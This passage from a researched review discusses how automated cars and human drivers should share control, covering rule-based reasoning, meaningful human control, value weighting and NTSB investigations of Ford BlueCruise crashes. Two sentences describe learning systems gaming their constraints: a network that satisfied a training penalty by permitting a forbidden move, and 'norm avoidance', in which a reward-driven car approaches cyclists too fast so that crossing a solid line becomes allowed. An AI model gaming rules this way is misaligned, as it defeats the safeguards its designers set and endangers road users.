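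Even the best method wrongly flagged one lawful driver in five. None of the methods learned that a driver may wait on green when the pedestrian is farther away, because nobody in the examples did so. The network had partly learned what drivers usually do instead of what the law allows, so it could mistake a tired driver who hesitated at a green light for an offender. On real roads, somebody would also have to pick out the law-abiding drivers first, which requires already knowing the rules. Sulc describes the paper's experiments as illustrations, not benchmarks.

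When Sulc added the requirement that at least one move be permitted only as a penalty during training, the network met it in three of five runs by again permitting the move that the written rule forbade. Sulc had to build the written rule in as a block that training could not undo.

### Two rules for a fatigued driver

Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration*, propose using written rules to decide who drives as well. "Neurosymbolic" systems combine neural networks, which learn from data, with symbols and rules that people can read. In the proposed framework, a program called a delegator gives control to the driver, the automation or both. It consults a shared store of rules, which also limits what the automation may do. The paper gives two examples:

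Turn(X, Y) :- Direction(X) ∧ Road(Y) ∧ Free(X, Y)

AIControl :- Fatigue(X) ∧ GreaterThan(X, limit)

The symbol ":-" means "if", and "∧" means "and". Under the first rule, the car may turn in direction X on road Y if the way is free. Under the second, the automation takes control if the driver's fatigue is above a limit.

Suppose the tired driver reaches a junction and wants to turn left while another car is approaching. The driver's fatigue score is 0.8, above the limit of 0.7, so the second rule gives control to the automation. The first rule permits the turn only when the way is free, so the automation has to wait until the other car has passed.

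The manager that Fuchs and colleagues designed also acts only after a constraint is broken, but it then chooses a driver purely by expected reward. A written fatigue rule would bind the manager whatever reward it had learned to predict.

Both rules are simplified examples, and a real car would need more. The turning rule has no condition for traffic lights or no-entry signs, so an empty road would be enough to permit a turn on red. The fatigue rule switches control at a single score, so if the score went from 0.69 to 0.71 and back, control could switch twice within seconds. A designer could prevent this by returning control only when the score fell well below the limit.

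The fatigue rule also includes no check that the automation can drive safely. Scaraggi and colleagues add that the human should take over when the AI's vision is faulty, but they do not specify which rule applies when the driver is exhausted and the camera is blinded. A third rule could override both and require the car to stop safely, though that also requires some working sensors.

The framework is an untested concept. The driving example shows how its parts would fit together, but it provides no evidence that they would make driving safer. Scaraggi and colleagues acknowledge that experts would have to write and update the rules, that logical reasoning can slow a system down, and that evaluation methods need standardising. They recommend hard limits over training penalties where obeying a rule is essential, which fits the result of Sulc's experiment.

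### "Safe distance", missing exceptions and borders

Traffic law may require a safe distance without giving a figure, but a program needs a specific number. As the RSS formula showed, that number depends heavily on the assumed braking and response time.

Supporters of written rules can reply that every driver and neural network also settles on some distance, and that a regulator or court can at least reject a written figure. This answers the complaint that the figure is arbitrary, but writing it down still gives up the benefits of vague law. As Salem and colleagues note, undefined terms keep the law flexible and allow it to develop, whereas a fixed number stays the same until somebody changes it. A graded permission like Sulc's avoids a sharp boundary, but a designer still has to choose the score at which the car refuses.

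Exceptions are a harder problem because nobody can list them all. A police officer may wave the car across a solid line, or a fallen tree may block the lane, and the exception for broken-down vehicles covers neither case. Defeasible logic makes it easy to add an exception but cannot show which ones are missing. Salem and colleagues recommend monitoring cars after they go on sale and correcting the rules. That should improve the rules over time, but some gaps will become apparent only when a car encounters them on the road.

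Traffic rules also differ between countries, even within the EU. A designer can keep the same vocabulary for lanes and lines and load a different set of rules for each country. If the next country lets drivers cross a solid line to pass a cyclist riding slower than 16 km/h, the designer can add that exception. It wouldn't apply to the tired driver, whose cyclist is riding at 20 km/h. Interpretation is harder to replace, because the meaning of a German rule depends on German commentaries and court decisions. Lawyers who know each country's legal methods would need to analyze its rules.

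### When a correct rule gets a false fact

A correct rule gives the wrong answer if the facts are wrong. If a camera mistakes a worn solid line for a dashed one, the reasoner will apply the rules correctly and still not prohibit overtaking. The chance of an error grows with the number of facts a conclusion depends on. If it depends on five facts, and the car gets each right 98% of the time independently, all five are right only about 90% of the time.

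The fatigue rule has the same weakness. No matter how clearly it is written, the car will take control from an alert driver whenever the drowsiness detector raises a false alarm, and most of the alarms in the previous section's example were false.

The experiments in this section barely address this problem, because they tested reasoning from accurate descriptions of the scene, which a car on the road does not always have. Salem's team entered the scenes by hand, Wang's system read text records, and Sulc's network received the exact distance to each pedestrian.

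Careful wording of a rule can limit the damage from a missing fact. In Prolog, anything unproven counts as false. Under the rule "do not overtake if there is oncoming traffic", a program will therefore allow the car to overtake if the camera misses an oncoming lorry. If the rule is instead "overtake only if the car has confirmed that the oncoming lane is clear", the missing information prevents the manoeuvre. However, the car will overtake less often, because in fog or before the brow of a hill it can confirm very little.

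The second wording does not help if the car wrongly confirms that the lane is clear. To detect that error, the car needs another source of information, such as a map that records where the solid lines are or a radar that can detect a lorry the camera missed. A guardian could also brake for the lorry regardless of the rules' output, but not if it relied on the same camera.

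## Following human reasons and values beyond the rules

A car can have accurate information, obey every rule and still drive badly. Suppose the tired driver's lane is just wide enough to pass the cyclist without touching the solid line, and the traffic code sets no minimum passing distance. Passing at 40 centimetres would keep the car on its own side of the road, but it could run the cyclist over if they wobbled. Crossing the line by 80 centimetres when there is no oncoming traffic would break the law but make the pass much safer.

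A car that follows fixed rules will cross a solid centre line to give a cyclist room only if its designers have ranked the cyclist's space above the line, and designers cannot foresee every situation. Some researchers therefore want cars to respond to the reasons behind the rules as well. A solid centre line is there to prevent head-on collisions, and that reason matters less on a long, empty stretch of road with a clear view.

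### Tracking and tracing

The idea of meaningful human control comes from debates about autonomous weapons, where critics feared that a machine might kill people without anyone being properly responsible. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it two conditions, which Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, set out for AI systems in general:

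- **Tracking:** the system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances.
- **Tracing:** at least one person who designs or interacts with the system has a proper moral and technical understanding of what it does and what effects it may have.

A thermometer illustrates tracking. Its mercury rises and falls with the temperature but doesn't respond to humidity, so it tracks only temperature. This suggests testing a car by changing one reason and seeing whether its driving changes. If a car would pass an empty cardboard box at the same distance as a cyclist, it isn't tracking the cyclist's safety. If it won't cross a solid line on a road that the police have closed to oncoming traffic, it is tracking the line rather than the line's purpose, which is to keep cars away from oncoming traffic.

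For the tired driver, at least four reasons are relevant, and two of them belong to the same person.

| Person | Reason | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Driver, at the moment | Get home sooner | Passing now |
| Driver, on reflection | Get home unhurt | Slowing down and taking a break |
| Cyclist | Have enough space | A wide pass, or a car that stays well back |
| Road authority | Prevent head-on collisions | Staying in the lane |

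The car can't satisfy all of these reasons at once. Tracking requires instead that each one could change what the car does. A car that always obeyed the driver would fail this requirement, and so would one that followed the lane markings whatever happened to the cyclist.

Tracing is harder to satisfy here. According to Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, a person who supervises an automated car without knowing the traffic rules lacks the required understanding. A half-asleep driver is not much better able to meet the condition. But tracing requires only one suitable person, who could be the engineer who decided how the car responds to drowsiness. That engineer would have to know how often the drowsiness detector is wrong and what happens to a cyclist when it is. If nobody at the manufacturer had thought about a drowsy driver drifting towards a centre line, tracing would fail, even though the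 law would still hold the driver responsible.

The 2021 paper turns the two conditions into four properties that engineers can design for. People and AI should have compatible representations of each other and of the situation. A person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. Each of the AI's actions should be linked to a person who knows they are responsible for it. Finally, the designers should define a "moral operational design domain", which covers where the system ought to operate as well as where it can. For example, a lane-centring system can keep steering for a driver who is falling asleep, but the designers may decide that it ought to do so only while it brings the car to a safe stop.

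### Twenty-four drivers and a hidden motorcyclist

To design for these properties, engineers need to be able to measure them. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) asked drivers how much control they felt they had and checked whether any data a car can record predicted their answers.

The participants were 24 licensed drivers aged 23 to 36 from the student and research community at Delft University of Technology. Each wore a virtual reality headset and held a steering wheel that could push back. The simulated car travelled at a fixed 50 km/h along a two-lane rural road, and the drivers had no pedals. Each trial lasted about 103 seconds, and the drivers had to overtake slower traffic by moving into the oncoming lane. In every trial with automation, the system silently failed to detect a motorcyclist and steered towards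 a side collision. The drivers knew that such failures could happen and that they had to intervene.

After one manual trial, each person drove four trials with haptic shared control and four with traded control, in random order. In the traded mode, the automation switched off when the driver applied more than 0.2 Nm of torque, and gradually returned once the driver had eased off for a second. Both modes were deliberately simple and lacked features such as takeover warnings.

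Drivers reacted to the failures sooner under shared control, stayed further from a collision with the motorcyclist, and never had to push the wheel as hard. They also intervened more often, as the researchers had predicted. The other four predicted differences, including less conflict between the two torques, did not appear. The comparison is rough because the researchers had to detect interventions and reactions differently in the two modes. It is also weak evidence about complacency, since drivers who face eight failures in 14 minutes have no time to become complacent.

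After each assisted trial, drivers rated seven statements from 1 to 10, five of them based on the properties above. The researchers had predicted 15 links between these five ratings and the recorded behaviour.

| What drivers rated | Measures expected to predict it | Links found |
|---|---|---|
| I had sufficient control | Reaction time, peak torque, steering reversals, jerkiness, time to collision | Reaction time, but in the opposite direction |
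| The car understood my intentions | Conflict between torques, number of interventions | Conflict, as predicted |
| I understood the car | Conflict, steering reversals | None |
| We were working together | Conflict, peak torque, steering reversals, number of interventions | None |
| I felt responsible | Number of interventions, distance from the automation's path | None |

Only one of the 15 predictions was confirmed. The more the driver and the automation steered against each other, the less the driver felt understood. That result (p = 0.001) holds after a strict adjustment for running 15 tests. Drivers who reacted later to the motorcyclist felt more in control, the reverse of what was predicted, but this result (p = 0.014) does not hold after the adjustment and may be a fluke. If it is real, George and colleagues suggest that a late reaction requires a bigger correction, which people may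 notice more. With only 24 people, the study could also have missed some real links.

Even the confirmed link is weak evidence of tracking. The automation followed a pre-recorded path and did not adapt to drivers' intentions. Drivers felt understood when the wheel happened not to resist them. A manufacturer could therefore raise this score by weakening the motor, without making the car respond to any more human reasons. The researchers accept that feeling in control does not prove that a driver is in control.

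Drivers rated their responsibility fairly high in both modes, with no significant difference between them. Telling people they were responsible seems to have been enough to make them feel responsible, whether or not the system gave them a fair chance to act on it. In exploratory comparisons, drivers rated shared control higher than traded control for sufficient control, understanding the car, working together, safety and trust. Those results need to be replicated with more drivers and with people outside a university.

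### Eighteen experts and a double yellow line

Tracking also requires a list of the reasons that matter. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, compiled one by interviewing 18 experts on automated vehicles, 12 of them academics and 6 from industry. All but one were based in the Netherlands, the United States or Britain. The experts worked through a written questionnaire online while a researcher mostly listened. They first answered questions about what an automated vehicle should consider when it plans a manoeuvre. The team split the answers into separate statements and sorted the reasons into 13 kinds, which fall roughly into four groups.

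| Group | Kinds of reason | An expert's example |
|---|---|---|
| Society | Legal compliance, social legitimacy, fairness, local norms, environment, public acceptance | Safety features should not be only for people who can afford them |
| The trip | Efficiency, comfort | Insisting on zero risk could mean never moving |
| Other road users | Reducing risk, managing interactions | Slowing down tells a pedestrian that it is safe to cross |
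| The person at the wheel | Constant monitoring, clear takeover requests, driver readiness | The system should not depend on a driver who stays alert throughout |

The experts then watched a video of a situation much like the tired driver's. An automated car is taking a passenger to an important meeting, on a road with solid double yellow lines. It comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. The opposite lane is empty at the moment, but no safe passing zone is visible.

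Many experts predicted that the car would stay behind because its makers had programmed it to obey the law. Several added that the driver would then lose patience, take over and overtake anyway. If they are right, an irritated human will still make the illegal pass when the car is strictly lawful, and the tired driver is also less capable than the car.

The experts disagreed about what the car should do. Only one, the only legal specialist, said outright that it should stay behind the cyclist. Several others said it should cross the lines, arguing that a long queue behind a bicycle creates its own risks, that cyclists find a car close behind them stressful, and that crawling along tires the driver. One thought people would consider the car stupid if it didn't use an empty lane. Another expected no conflict, because British law allows drivers to pass a cyclist who is slow enough.

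Some of these disagreements are about facts or local law, and better information could settle them. Others are harder to settle because the same reason can support opposite actions. One expert cited safety as a reason to stay behind the cyclist, and another cited it as a reason to pass. The second expert also wanted automated cars to match the speed of surrounding traffic when keeping to the limit would add risk, but not to copy local drivers who ignore the rules at roundabouts.

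Suryana and colleagues draw three guidelines from the interviews. Safety always comes first. When strict legality conflicts with comfort, efficiency or environmental goals, the car should do what is practical, provided that safety is fully maintained. Obeying the law remains the default, and any departure from it must be justified and limited.

Whether the car may pass the cyclist depends on the proviso about safety. Suppose the tired driver's car slows to the legal 80 km/h, moves out 30 metres behind the cyclist and returns 20 metres ahead. Gaining 50 metres on a cyclist riding at 20 km/h takes three seconds, during which the car and an oncoming vehicle at 80 km/h would each cover 67 metres. The car therefore needs at least 133 metres of clear road, plus a margin. If its sensors can confirm that distance, the second guideline allows the pass. If they can't, the car should wait under both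 the guidelines and the law. This is likely wherever a road authority has painted a solid line because drivers can't see far enough.

The interviews are better evidence of which reasons experts consider relevant than of how most experts would weigh them. Interviewers asked about the video only in terms of what would happen and why. Only some participants volunteered an opinion on what should happen, so the apparent majority for crossing the lines comes from a few people.

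### Values as a sum

One way to build such reasons into a machine is to write them as a goal function, a formula that scores each possible action. Gros, Kester and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Ethical Challenges in Automated Vehicles*, propose a version called augmented utilitarianism for cars at Level 3 and above. It judges an action by its outcome, as ordinary utilitarianism does, but also by who acts, what kind of action it is and how the people affected experience it. A pass that terrifies the cyclist therefore counts as harmful even if nobody gets hurt.

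In the proposed procedure, the public supplies the values that guide the car. Researchers start with a few attributes, such as physical damage, psychological damage, moral responsibility, legality and damage to the vehicle. A large and varied sample of people ranks them in high-risk and low-risk scenarios, explains the rankings and suggests missing attributes. Regulators check the result against the law, and the process repeats as attitudes change. Engineers remain responsible for how well the car perceives and predicts, while society decides its goals. Gros and colleagues call this having a human "before the loop" because people exercise control in advance instead of taking the wheel.

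In its simplest form, the car would calculate the total harm of each plan,

H = Σ w·h,

where h is the amount of each kind of harm, w is its weight, and the car chooses the plan with the lowest H. The following figures are invented.

| Kind of harm | Weight | Follow the cyclist | Cross the line to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical (expected) | 10 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Psychological | 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
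| Illegality | w | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | 0.5 | 0.4 + w |

The car crosses the line if the weight on illegality, w, is below 0.1 and follows the cyclist if it is above. If physical harm had a weight of 30 instead of 10, the totals would be 0.9 for following and 1.0 + w for crossing, and the car would follow the cyclist whatever the value of w. In a weighted sum, enough of a minor benefit can outweigh a more important consideration, whereas under the rulebooks in the previous section no amount of delay could justify crossing the line.

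Gros and colleagues describe the procedure but report no results from it and no driving tests of such a function. They make a good case for asking people to explain their choices. The Moral Machine, a huge online survey about unavoidable crashes, recorded whom people would save, but not why. A preference for saving children could reflect their vulnerability or the years they have left to live, and how a car should treat a frail adult depends on which reason applies.

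### Ethical rules at run time

Another approach keeps values as rules that software applies while the machine is working. These are called SLEEC rules because they cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural concerns. Each has a default followed by "unless" clauses, like the legal exceptions in the previous section. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) built a system that enforces them.

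One example is a care robot that helps patients with diabetes to exercise. If the patient stops exercising, the robot shows the next exercise after a minute. If the patient has done too few repetitions, it encourages them instead. If it has already encouraged them, it asks how they are and what they would like to do. If exercise has caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse. When several of these conditions apply, the robot acts on the last one.

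For the tired driver, a rule in the same style might be:

1. If there is a cyclist ahead and the centre line is solid, stay behind.
2. Unless the car has followed for two minutes and has confirmed that the oncoming lane is clear, in which case pass with 1.5 metres of space.
3. Unless the driver is drowsy, in which case stay well back and suggest a place to stop.

The third clause applies, so the car stays behind. If a designer swapped the second and third clauses, the car would overtake once two minutes had passed, even with a drowsy driver. The order of the clauses sets priorities, as weights do in a goal function, but a reader can spot a misplaced clause more easily than a poorly chosen weight.

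The values in this system come from its designers. They wrote nine rules and revised them after interviewing four academics who had published on SLEEC methods. Patients and nurses had no part in this process. Even the four academics disagreed about which value is served by the rule that stops the robot from sharing a patient's data without consent. Two saw it as protecting the patient's autonomy, and a third saw it as merely following the law.

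The software monitors the robot's situation, works out which clauses apply and sends the robot the resulting instructions. In 750 test cases with randomly chosen conditions, it produced the expected instruction every time. The whole process took 76 milliseconds on average and 104 at most, including communication over Wi-Fi. A car at 90 km/h covers about two metres in 76 milliseconds, so this delay is unlikely to be the obstacle to using the method for overtaking decisions.

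The perfect score shows only that the software follows its rules, not that the rules are right, because the expected answers came from those same rules. The tests also used simulated conditions, so the software never had to work out from a camera image whether somebody was in pain. In a car, it would rely on the drowsiness detector and be affected by that detector's false alarms.

### Who gets to bend a rule

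People disagree about values, and neither method resolves the disagreement. Gros and colleagues accept that complete agreement is unrealistic and hope for a rough consensus. But in a country where most people drive, a representative sample will include many more people who have been stuck behind a bicycle than daily cyclists. Averaging their answers could give little weight to cyclists' fear, although cyclists bear most of the risk. A fair procedure would probably have to protect some interests regardless of the majority's views, and somebody would have to choose which.

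A formula can also make a contested choice look like a technical setting. In the example above, changing the weight on illegality from 0.09 to 0.11 determines whether the car breaks the law, yet few people would notice the change. Supporters can reply, as with written rules, that a neural network also makes such trade-offs, but they are hidden. That is a good argument for writing the weights down, but only if the manufacturer publishes them.

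Permission to break rules is also easy to abuse. If an important meeting justifies crossing a solid line, any passenger can claim to have one, and the car cannot check. A manufacturer might sell a more "practical" driving style to customers who want to arrive sooner. The software may also find loopholes. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, warns of "norm avoidance", in which a system that learns from rewards games the norms it is supposed to follow. For example, if the car may cross a solid line when it is too close to a cyclist to brake, a system rewarded for short journeys could learn to approach cyclists too fast so that it is allowed to cross.

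These problems favour narrow exceptions over general permission to weigh the law against everything else. An exception might require the car to confirm that the road is clear, apply only to minor breaches, and never depend on how rushed the driver is. The car could also record every breach and the reason for it. One expert interviewed by Suryana and colleagues suggested logging red-light violations for public accountability, and the same could be done for crossing solid lines. These problems also make the legal specialist's position look stronger, because strict obedience is much easier to check, even though it will sometimes produce a worse result on a particular road.

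### Help that frees and help that controls

The driver's autonomy is one of the values at stake. If autonomy means being able to act on one's own reasons, assistance can increase it. A driver who can no longer turn their neck easily may be able to keep driving because the car monitors the blind spot. A driver who wants to give a cyclist plenty of room can do so more reliably if the car detects oncoming traffic.

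The same assistance reduces autonomy when it resists what the driver is trying to do, or does so much that the driver no longer decides anything. In the Delft experiment, one participant felt less responsible under shared control because the wheel seemed to force certain moves, and another felt less responsible under traded control after becoming physically disengaged from the steering. George and colleagues conclude that designers should avoid both extremes, though these individual comments don't show how common either feeling is.

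The tired driver shows why obeying the driver isn't enough to respect autonomy. At the wheel, the driver wants to keep going at 90 km/h. After a night's sleep, they might well be glad that the car slowed down, and say that they wanted above all to get home. On that view, the intervention served the driver's aims against a passing impulse. But designers could use this reasoning to excuse almost any interference, because they can always claim to know what the driver really wants.

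One safeguard is for the car to ask a rested driver how firmly it should intervene if it later detects drowsiness. The driver could change that choice later, when rested again. The car would then be acting on the driver's own decision instead of a guess based on past speeding. Where there is time, it could also encourage the driver once and then ask, as the care robot does with a reluctant patient. Neither safeguard accounts for the cyclist, who never agreed to the driver's settings. A driver's autonomy is a reason for the car to leave personal choices alone, such as whether to stop for coffee or carry on at a lower speed, but it is a much weaker reason for letting a drowsy person pass a cyclist at 90 km/h.

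## The case against sharing control

All the designs so far assume that a driver and a car will do better by dividing the driving. Critics object that it is hard to tell who is doing what when a person and a computer turn the same wheel. They also argue that a person who only has to supervise a machine that is usually right will stop watching it.

The complaints lead to different remedies in *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022), the written version of a debate held in lectures for ten years. De Winter objects to sharing control and wants the machine to do alone whatever it does better than people. He favours self-driving where that works, automatic emergency braking and, if speeding is a worry, limiters that make it impossible. Abbink's objection is to having drivers supervise the automation. He expects cars to need human help for a long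 time, so he would keep the driver steering with haptic guidance and accepts emergency braking only as a back-up. Toyota's Guardian also backs up an active driver, though it can do much more than brake.

### Small gains and a wheel that is hard to read

De Winter argues that haptic guidance barely improves on ordinary driving. In one simulator study he cites, drivers on a narrow road were on average 8.7 cm from the lane centre without help and 7.4 cm with it. In another study, on a wider road, guidance reduced the distance from 23 cm to about 15 cm. He sees no reason to involve a driver, since automated lane keeping can hold the centre without one.

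Guidance can also make people drive faster. On the narrow road, drivers averaged 113 km/h with it and 106 km/h without it, and the higher speed adds about 15% to the energy of a crash. Researchers prevented the increase by weakening the guidance at high speed, but drivers then get less help when a mistake does the most damage.

The feel of the wheel can also be ambiguous. If the driver happens to follow the car's intended path, or holds the wheel loosely, the guiding force may be too faint to feel. The driver then can't tell by feel whether the car is already on its intended path or the assistance is off, which human factors researchers call a loss of mode awareness. Volvo's Pilot Assist, which steers with the driver, needs status lights and hands-on-wheel warnings, so the driver still has to read a display.

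De Winter's strongest evidence comes from emergencies. In a simulator study by Bhardwaj and others, a car had to steer around a pedestrian. The automation usually steered correctly, but in some trials it steered into oncoming traffic. De Winter assumes that real automation would steer correctly in 99% of emergencies, and calculates that 1,000 emergencies would lead to 10 collisions if it steers alone, 55 if it shares control with strong guidance, and 228 with weak guidance. Drivers who shared control corrected some of the automation's mistakes, but more often they caused a collision that its steering would have avoided.

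The 99% is an assumption, though, and the calculation covers only real emergencies, not the times when a car swerves for a pedestrian who isn't there. The steering wheel was disconnected when the automation steered alone, so a driver could not have resisted a needless swerve.

Abbink and De Winter also disagree about whether emergency braking belongs in the argument. Abbink points out that it acts only at the last moment, for example 0.8 seconds before a collision, and that nobody floors the accelerator trusting the brakes to save them. De Winter accuses him of excluding the most successful counterexample. Abbink has the stronger argument, because a function that acts for one second gives the driver little reason to stop watching the road during the rest of the trip. De Winter is still right that emergency braking saves lives by acting without the driver.

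### Watching a machine that is usually right

Supervision gets harder as the automation improves, because a driver who repeatedly checks it and finds nothing wrong has less reason to check again. In an experiment by Radlmayr and others, cited by de Winter and colleagues, people braked later in a critical situation if their automation had been 100% reliable than if it had been 50% reliable. They may have assumed that the car would handle it.

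In another simulator study, Flemisch and others switched the automation off without warning just before a bend. Every driver who had been supervising it left the road, while drivers with haptic guidance stayed in their lane. De Winter objects that a total sensor failure at the worst possible moment is very rare. That is fair, but a car can also fail to recognise an obstacle when all its sensors are working.

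Lack of practice may add to the problem. In a 1958 laboratory experiment, people learned to keep a model plane level and then stopped for one or two years. When they resumed, they performed worse at first and took about 15 minutes to regain their skill. That is quick, but a driver with two seconds to avoid a lorry would not have time to relearn. Direct evidence that automation erodes driving skill is scarce, partly because researchers would need one group of drivers to avoid automation for a long time.

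Automation does not always make drivers inattentive. In some experiments it improved their awareness of the road, probably because drivers who had a reason to stay attentive could use their spare capacity to look around. Having more time to take over also helps. Early takeover studies found that mistakes were common when drivers had only a few seconds, and Petermeijer expects few mistakes when they have plenty of time. Mercedes's first Level 3 system could give 10 seconds' notice, enough to travel 167 metres at its top speed of 60 km/h. A Level 2 driver gets no notice when the car fails to detect something.

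Most of this evidence comes from simulators, where people know that they can't be hurt and that the researchers have probably planned a surprise. Petermeijer therefore asks for data from real driving.

### What human-AI experiments found

Critics of sharing control can also cite the meta-analysis mentioned in the first section, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers. An effect size is one measured difference, so an experiment with several conditions or measures produces more than one. Scaraggi and colleagues mistakenly describe the 370 effect sizes as experiments.

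Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the counts may contain errors. The table shows the average differences, measured in standard deviations. A negative number means the person and the AI did worse together.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
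|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Together, compared with the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Together, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The last figure for 2026 rests on 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, because most experiments never tested the AI alone.

Both analyses found that AI usually helps people, but that the better partner would usually have done better alone. In the 2024 analysis, the combination outperformed both partners when the person was stronger (+0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (−0.54). People identified birds in photographs with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, but together they reached 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73%, people 55%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to ignore the AI.

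If that pattern held for driving, it would support each side of the debate on part of the task. A Level 2 car cannot complete an ordinary trip by itself, so the realistic alternative to sharing control is a person driving alone, who would do worse than the combination. Where the machine is clearly better, as in braking within a fraction of a second, adding a person would make the result worse.

But the pattern may not hold for driving. About 85% of the 2024 effect sizes came from tasks where people chose among fixed options, and in over 95% of the systems the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Someone labelling a bird, unlike a driver, has time to think and loses little by being wrong. These experiments measured how well people use advice, but driving with partial automation depends more on whether the driver is still paying attention after an hour without any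 advice.

In the 2026 analysis, combinations of a person and an AI did better when each handled different parts of the task. That would favour having the driver steer while the car controls the speed, rather than having both steer. However, the finding is exploratory, and the 2024 analysis included only three experiments that divided the work this way, with no statistically significant gain.

### Two crashes in hands-free mode

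The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated two crashes in which drivers were using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system. Its report, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), describes how the driver and the car failed together.

On 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E on a motorway in San Antonio hit a stationary Honda at 75 mph (120 km/h), killing the Honda's driver. In the last five seconds, the Ford's driver was mostly looking at the central screen, which showed directions to a charging station. He looked at the road three times, for at most 0.4 seconds in total. Eight days later in Philadelphia, at 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E was doing 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone when it hit two stationary cars, killing both their drivers. The Ford's driver was drunk and probably using her phone. In both crashes, neither the Ford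 nor its driver braked or steered away.

Each car had several safeguards, and all of them had gaps.

| Safeguard | Gap |
|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | Did not slow for stationary vehicles above 65 mph |
| Emergency braking | Probably could not cope with a stationary car at that speed at night |
| Distraction alert | Reset its timer after a brief glance at the road, and could not tell the road from a phone held in front of it |
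| Speed assistance | Was optional, and let drivers set a speed 20 mph over the limit |
| Restriction to mapped motorways | Still allowed hands-free driving in a work zone |

BlueCruise's distraction alert sounded only after a driver had looked away for five unbroken seconds, and a glance of 0.2 seconds at the road restarted the count. A driver who repeatedly looked away for 4.9 seconds and glanced back for 0.2 could spend 96% of the trip looking elsewhere without an alert. In San Antonio, the system rated the driver as attentive during the last five seconds before the crash, with medium to high confidence. However, Jalopnik's *Drivers Behind The Wheel Of Two Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes* reports that it had alerted him twice in the 30 seconds before the crash.

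Ford's cruise control left stationary vehicles entirely to the driver and the emergency brakes because, at high speed, the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stationary car and make the car brake unnecessarily. The owner's manual told drivers to watch the road at all times and said that the cruise control was not a crash avoidance system, so the law and the manual were clear that the driver was responsible. But even a driver who had read the whole manual would not have known about this limit on the cruise control, because the manual did not mention it.

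In both cases, the driver ahead had just swerved around the stationary vehicles, although the one in Philadelphia then lost control and hit a barrier. The danger was hard to handle, but an attentive driver could avoid it.

Ford pointed out that the NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" (Skores, 2026, *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*). This strengthens the critics' argument, because the system worked as Ford had designed it and still did not prevent the crashes. But drunk and distracted drivers also kill people in ordinary cars, and two crashes cannot show whether the automation made such deaths more likely.

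A crash in Katy, Texas, in June 2026 shows that drivers' accounts of who was in control can be wrong. A Tesla raced down a residential street at over 70 mph and hit a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, but the NTSB found that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator to full speed (Condon, 2026, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*). He may have been confused or defending himself. Either way, the car obeyed a command that no safe driver would have given, the kind of error de Winter wants to remove.

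### Ways to keep the driver involved

Supporters of partial automation can argue that better monitoring would have caught the driver in San Antonio. The NTSB wants Ford to add up short glances away from the road over a longer period, distinguish looking at a phone from looking at the road behind it, and combine different kinds of alert. The driver looked away for at least 4.6 of the last 5 seconds before the crash, so a running total would probably have flagged him. Consumer crash-test programmes in Europe and the United States already apply stricter tests to monitoring systems. But the systems in these crashes lacked the improvements the NTSB wants, which are so far only recommendations.

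A drowsiness detector is needed to catch a tired driver who is looking straight ahead. Ford's detects drowsiness from uneven steering, so it is unavailable in hands-free mode, when a tired driver has the least to keep them awake. A camera image from two seconds before the San Antonio crash showed the driver's left eye apparently closed and his right eye half open, although the NTSB attributed the crash to distraction.

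Abbink's answer is to keep the driver steering. The simulator study *SAE Level-3 Automation* (2021), from Delft University of Technology and the simulator maker Cruden, found that haptic guidance made takeovers safer than a plain handover did, but that the guidance needs to adapt to the urgency and the driver's intentions. Petermeijer and others compared traded and shared control on a test track, where the automation steered uncomfortably close to a parked car. With traded control, drivers took over, which switched the automation off. Shared control let drivers correct the steering while the automation stayed on, and they preferred it even though they felt the wheel resist.

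Some cars on public roads already have simple lane-keeping torque, but it has not been especially popular. In a study of production cars, drivers trusted it less than adaptive cruise control, partly because it was uncomfortable. Petermeijer also warns that there is little evidence that keeping drivers' hands on the task keeps their attention on it. After months of use, a driver might hold the wheel while thinking about something else, and a short simulator session or an afternoon on a test track can't rule that out.

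The remaining answer is to limit where and how fast a system works. Petermeijer suggests trading control on simple roads, where the car can warn the driver early, and sharing it where nobody can predict when the automation will fail. Manufacturers already sell cars with such limits, but the limits have to match what the car can do. Ford's BlueCruise allowed hands-free driving at up to 80 mph, but its cruise control ignored stationary vehicles above 65 mph, leaving the driver with only the emergency brakes as a back-up. The NTSB recommends maximum speeds that reflect a system's overall capabilities, and wants Ford to keep emergency braking switched on whenever BlueCruise is in use.

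## Whether the driver, the profile or the law has the final say

Ford let drivers set a speed 20 mph over the limit, so in those cars a customer's preference could override the law. Another manufacturer might refuse the setting or offer it only to experienced drivers. For any car with adjustable settings, somebody has to decide what a driver may change and what the car should do when the driver's command, a stored preference and the traffic rules conflict.

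### Checking a driver's request

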